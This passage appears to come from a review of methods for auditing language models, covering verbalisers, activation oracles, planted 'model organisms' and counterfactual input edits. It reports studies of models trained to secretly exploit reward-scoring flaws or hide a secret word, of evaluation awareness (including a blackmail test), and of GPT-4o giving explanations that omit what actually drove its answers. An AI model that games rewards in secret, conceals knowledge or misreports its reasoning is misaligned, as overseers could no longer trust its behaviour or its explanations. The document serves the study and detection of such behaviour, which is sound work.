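The last row should be zero if the verbalisers reported only what the audited model knew. The first row is weaker evidence, because a verbaliser that has never seen an invented word is unlikely to produce it. The other two rows used a dataset with at most ten possible answers per question, so guesses would sometimes be right. But guessing does not affect the main comparison, in which the verbalisers did about as well whether or not the audited model knew the facts.

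In a natural language autoencoder, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model and so shares its knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whether a description draws on the activation or on that knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from made-up documents about supposed flaws in the systems that score models during training, and had then learned to exploit them in secret. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned these flaws and sometimes even named the fictitious study that described them. Because the verbaliser had inherited the altered model's knowledge, its descriptions are good evidence that the model knew about the flaws, but weaker evidence that a particular activation represented them. Verbalisers trained on a later layer did not mention the general idea of such flaws, which suggests that the activations contributed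 something.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered model, and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The verbaliser recovered the word for most of the models. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models' activations share, including information about the input text, so the word probably came from what the altered model had learned.

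If the hospital had trained its model further on past hiring decisions, the auditor could similarly use a verbaliser built from the original model, which was not trained on those decisions. If the verbaliser describes a preference in the trained model's activations but not in the original's, that preference is unlikely to come from the verbaliser itself. She should also give a language model the résumé without any activation and ask it to guess the hiring model's reasoning. If the guesses match the verbaliser's descriptions, she has learned nothing from the descriptions that she could not have guessed from the résumé.

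An activation may contain information about the cause of an answer that the description leaves out. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and ran each question again without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the model's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the verbalisers' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

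## Checking explanations against outcomes that can be observed

Denamganaï knew that the verbalisers had missed the hints because removing a hint changed the model's answer, which anyone can observe without a probe. Grading explanations against behaviour therefore gives an auditor a reference measure that others can check. She can test her tools on a model whose behaviour she chose in advance, change an input so that a hidden belief should become stronger or weaker, or edit the input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

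### Networks trained on a known function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, for example:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

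The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests would show which steps the network takes, and where.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, in every way that fitted its activations. The circuits had about 536 interpretations each on average, or some 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchanges to test which neurons could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments that passed every test, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem allows any invertible map between a network and an algorithm. Here each step had to correspond to particular neurons, and several answers still passed.

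Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 for those with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, so a large model that performs many tasks may be less ambiguous than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects larger models not to have multiple interpretations should show why.

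Researchers who train a network on a known function therefore know what it should output, but not how it computes that output. Some of the competing interpretations could be true together, because a network can compute the same thing in two different places. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. That would be enough for a hospital that only wants to predict a model's recommendations, but not for deciding whether the model's statement "I checked her licence first and then her experience" is accurate.

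### Models with a planted behaviour

Because nobody can search a language model exhaustively, researchers train one to have a behaviour they have chosen, then test whether a tool can find it. They call a model trained this way a model organism. *Pando* (2026) uses models trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a decision tree to ten named fields. An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict the model's answers to new inputs. Because the researchers chose the rule, they know which fields matter and can check whether a tool's scores pick them out.

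A tool that finds planted behaviour may still miss behaviour that arose naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether a tool that finds behaviour planted in one way also finds behaviour planted in another. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the models trained for a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

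The tools' success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of those methods changed with the quirk and the base model. The clearest difference was between direct training and distillation. In distillation, a new model learns the quirk only from the responses of a model that already has it. Activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are stylistically unnatural and leave a trace that is missing from distilled models. If so, the tools succeed on planted quirks partly by detecting traces of the training method.

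Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training had damaged the 80 car-buying models they examined. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a classifier could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did less damage. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations directly into words, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. The researchers found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. The training method could have affected both the models' abilities and the logit lens's success, so these correlations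 don't prove that the damage itself hid the behaviour.

The hospital's auditor could train copies of her model to favour applicants from one agency and check whether her audit detects the preference. She should plant the preference in several ways, including distillation, and report the range of results. Even then, she would not know whether a preference the model picked up in ordinary training would fall within that range, or where.

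### Changing what the model should believe

Some explanations concern a belief that researchers can't observe or be certain they have produced, such as the model's belief that it is being tested. They can still change a prompt in a way that should strengthen or weaken the belief, then check whether a measure of it changes as expected. Psychologists use this kind of check, called a manipulation check, to confirm that an experiment changed the state it was meant to change.

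Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they had their verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They flagged the transcript if a grading model found that at least one description referred to a test, and not merely to a subject or format common in tests. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They then made three comparisons:

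| Change | Expected awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Higher in evaluations | More than 5% of transcripts flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of real coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a "being tested" direction in the activations | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | Moved as expected in all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower in all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

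In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its own words, so the measure picks up something that reading the responses would miss. The measure flagged only 2 of the 50 coding sessions that served as the main control, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Ordinary user conversations also had low rates. But with only 50 coding sessions, a 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from real use.

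Each comparison's result could also arise because the verbaliser responds to the layout of benchmark questions, as some probes for evaluation awareness may do. Some of its descriptions named the benchmark. The model may have represented "this is a well-known type of coding problem" without representing that someone was testing it, and the verbaliser, which has information about the same benchmarks, could have added the claim about testing. Rewriting the prompts doesn't rule this out, because a rewrite can change the layout as well as the realism. For example, one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory.

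The steering experiment is better on this point because it kept the prompts the same. But the researchers derived the direction from a prompt that announces a test, and added it to the activations at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. The result shows that the verbaliser can report the idea of a test when someone inserts it, but not that the model had formed that idea by itself in the other two comparisons.

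The results suggest that the measure is probably related to evaluation awareness. They do not show whether it tracks the model's belief about its own situation or only its recognition of test-like material, or whether either affects the response. A stronger design would include rewrites that change a prompt's style as much as the realistic ones do but leave it as artificial as the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's awareness of being tested. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and the measure can miss awareness altogether. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model stated that it was being tested in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The 50 tokens were a small sample of responses several thousand tokens long, and even tokens next to an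 explicit mention of a test often showed no sign of awareness.

### Editing one concept at a time

An auditor can test a reason more directly when it cites something in the input. If the model says it relied on a nurse's experience, changing her experience should change the recommendation.

Matton and colleagues turned the gender swap in their nursing example into a general procedure:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages and genders.
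2. It rewrites the question to remove or replace one concept, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. The audited model answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The researchers compare each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cite it.

They measure the effect of an edit by how far it changes the distribution of answers:

effect = Σ p′(y) ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

where p(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit and p′(y) the probability after it. If an edit raises the chance of a recommendation from 0.5 to 0.9, the effect is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between the effects and the citation rates. A statistical model pools information across questions, because each question has only a few concepts.

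One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven. The model had to say which of them was "generally incompetent", or that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
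| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o scored −0.34 because it cited factors that barely affected its answers and omitted the ones that affected them most. It almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the edit removed the men's wealth, the model often chose the man asking for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group, a reason it never gave in its explanations.

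GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although its explanations also omitted the influence of wealth. A correlation can be high even when an explanation omits an important concept, so an auditor should read the individual effects as well as the score. The overall scores are also imprecise. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 (90% interval 0.42 to 1.00) and GPT-4o scored 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86). On 30 medical questions, these two models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old, scored between 0.30 and 0.50.

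The procedure depends on clean edits, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. Correlated concepts also cause problems. If an edit removes a nurse's age but leaves her thirty years of experience, the model can still infer that she isn't young, and age will seem to have had less influence than it did.

### Letting other facts change too

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid some of these problems by generating their own texts. They first write a causal model of the facts. In their data for screening job applicants, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. Random numbers determine everything the causal model leaves open. A language model then turns the facts into a personal statement, using a given writing template and persona.

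To change an applicant's gender, the researchers keep the random numbers, template and persona, recalculate every fact that depends on gender, and generate the statement again. They then compare the audited model's outputs for the two statements. The causal model defines what should change, so nobody has to judge whether an edit changed the right things.

LIBERTy measures a different effect from Matton and colleagues' edits. Suppose that changing only a nurse's gender lowers her chance of a recommendation by 2 percentage points, and that the resulting changes in education and experience lower it by another 6. Matton and colleagues' method is meant to estimate the 2 points, and LIBERTy the total of 8. A nurse who asks whether the model penalized her for her gender probably means the 2-point effect, so an auditor should decide which effect an explanation is about before grading it.

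Toker and colleagues used these effects to grade methods that estimate the importance of concepts, not models' own explanations. They report an error, where 0 is perfect, and an order score, which measures how often a method correctly judges which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. The best method, which looks for an existing text that resembles the original but differs in the concept, had an average error of 0.34 and an order score of 0.74. Erasing concepts from activations with LEACE had an error of 0.65 and an order score of 0.46, about what guessing would achieve.

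The LEACE result covers only open models and one disease-diagnosis dataset, but the best method did about as well there as elsewhere (0.36 and 0.75). Part of the gap may come from the difference between the two interventions, since erasing a symptom from the activations does not change the other facts that depend on it. In a sample of cases where the researchers compared rankings, every method, including one based on TCAV, missed at least one of the three most important concepts at least once.

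The reference effects are exact only for these synthetic texts and under the assumed causal relationships, so Toker and colleagues call them a "silver" standard. Real résumés may be related to gender in ways that the causal model leaves out.

### Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, apply input edits to behaviour that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

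1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. An investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, sampling 30 new responses each time.
4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

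In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function that returns random whole numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

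Karvonen and colleagues take their correct answers only from the measured effects of the edits, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard cases in between. Renaming the parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so that claim is labelled true. The wide gap between the thresholds reduces the risk that chance variation leads to a wrong label. If a behaviour occurs half the time and the edit has no effect, the difference between two sets of 30 responses still has a standard error of about 13 points.

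They then tested whether reading activations helps predict these outcomes. A language model received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a verbaliser from a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

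| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With verbaliser | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The tools also didn't help on a second audited model, Qwen3-8B, or when the predictor could make more calls or read more tokens.

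This is because the verbaliser's output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The causal link was explicit for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

Some of the verbaliser's descriptions misled the predictor. In one task, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch but didn't name a channel, and the model looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate that changing the default would change the model's behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default stopped the behaviour.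 The descriptions helped in another case, where Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma represented this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change the recommendation.

### Why the tools did better on planted behaviour

The same kinds of tools have helped uncover planted behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited supposed flaws in its scoring system. With the verbaliser, the agent could identify the cause without access to training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools.

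Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the cause is in the prompt. Training can plant a concept that appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a word that the context doesn't account for. In the natural cases, the cause was something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so finding it in the activations added no new information. Predicting the behaviour required identifying which of the many things in the prompt had produced it. Success on planted behaviour is therefore evidence that a tool can detect content that the prompt doesn't account for, but not that it can explain an ordinary decision about a nurse.

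The negative result covers only tools that read activations, so it is not evidence against interventions. Tools that could swap or erase parts of the activations were excluded because using them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviours with clear causes that a prompt edit can isolate, but auditors need these tools most when no such edit exists. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the cases that can be checked is still a bad sign for the others.

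A tool might also be useful for suggesting explanations that an auditor then tests. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the verbaliser to explain odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the verbaliser's explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions may have made guessing easier, because whoever wrote them already knew the answer, but an auditor should at least ask for such guesses before crediting a tool with a discovery.

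### Matching activations and matching behaviour

The verbaliser is trained to help reconstruct activations, and a better reconstruction need not preserve what matters for behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small network that edits a model's activations at a middle layer. The models judged moral dilemmas, using prompts that either did or did not suggest that each dilemma's author was in the wrong. The edits had to reproduce the effect of adding or removing that suggestion.

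The researchers trained one version of the editor to match the activations that the other prompt would have produced, and another to match the model's next-word probabilities. They scored both by

recovery = 1 − (remaining difference in next-word probabilities) / (difference without any edit)

On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, matching activations gave better reconstruction at the middle layer than matching probabilities, but recovery was only 20.4%, compared with 47.8% for matching probabilities. On Gemma-4-E4B, recovery could be negative, meaning that the edits moved the model's output further from the target than making no edits would have.

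The version trained on probabilities could be expected to do better on a measure of probabilities, so the negative recovery is more informative. It shows that an edit can bring activations closer to their target while making behaviour worse. This may happen because squared error gives the most weight to large differences, even when the output depends on small ones. Im and colleagues did not test a verbaliser, but their result is a reason to judge reconstructed activations by their effect on the model's behaviour.

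### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

The main objection to all these tests is that an explanation can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the internal process. The 85 XOR circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs, so no comparison of outputs on those inputs can show which circuit the full network relies on. Testing more inputs can rule out some explanations, but it cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same outputs.

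Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own responses, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. A model can thus learn to give reasons that pass a behavioural test without using information about the process that produced its answers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment can test, not as an account of the computation.

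Backups can mislead an auditor when she edits inputs, as they can when she disables components. Suppose the hospital's model recommends any nurse with long experience or a specialist qualification, and an applicant has both. Removing only one doesn't change the recommendation, so an auditor who edits one fact at a time would wrongly mark both reasons as false. She should also remove both together.

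How much the objection matters depends on whether the explanation is about the model's behaviour or the process behind it. "You would have been recommended with two more years of experience" is about behaviour, and the auditor can test it by adding two years to the résumé and running the model again. "I weighed your experience against your qualifications" is about process, and the same kind of test could show at most that the recommendation depends on both.
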